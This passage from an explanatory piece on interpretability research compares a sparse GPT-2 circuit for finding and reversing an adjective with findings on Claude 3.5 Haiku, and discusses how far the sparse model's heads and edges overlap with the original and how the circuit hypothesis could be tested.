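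They consider this consistent with the results of Kamath and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results do broadly agree, since certain heads in both models find the adjective and reverse its meaning. But in Haiku, the features for the idea of an opposite acted on the query side. The sparse GPT-2 account puts them mainly on the key side, although an appendix lists features for size and opposition among those that activate one head's query. The GPT-2 case study also relies on attributions alone, while Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features and saw the answer change.

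### A different model

When we explain how the sparse GPT-2 finds "small", we are explaining a network with different weights from the original. Draye and colleagues say they don't aim to preserve the original circuits, and they measured how far the two models differ. In the name task and a task about choosing a larger number, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. The overlap in single edges was only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that training partly reorganised the computation rather than only removing unimportant edges.

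The overlap in heads is hard to judge without knowing how many heads they compared. If we chose k of GPT-2's 144 heads at random for each model, we would expect k/144 of them to match. For 9 heads that is about 6%, but for 61 heads it is 42%, which is within the range they found. The overlap in edges has a proper baseline and suggests a real but weak resemblance.

Similar predictions don't show that the two models work the same way, either. The original model may spread a task over many heads that compensate for one another, while the sparse model relies on a few. The two would then give similar answers on ordinary text but respond very differently when we remove a head.

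How much this matters depends on which model we want to understand. If we use the sparse model in place of the original, a circuit found in it describes the model we are running. Replacing the original may be practical for some purposes. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.2 1B and a context of 8,192 tokens, a sparse version that kept about 0.4% of its edges retrieved facts from long texts about as well as a dense version given the same additional training. The sparse version scored 0.919 on one test and 0.922 on another, while the dense version scored 0.918 and 0.925.

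The sparse circuit is still an untested hypothesis about the original GPT-2. To test it on the large-to-small prompt, we could suppress the opposition features in the original model, leave all its attention patterns free to change, and check whether the last position attends less to "large".
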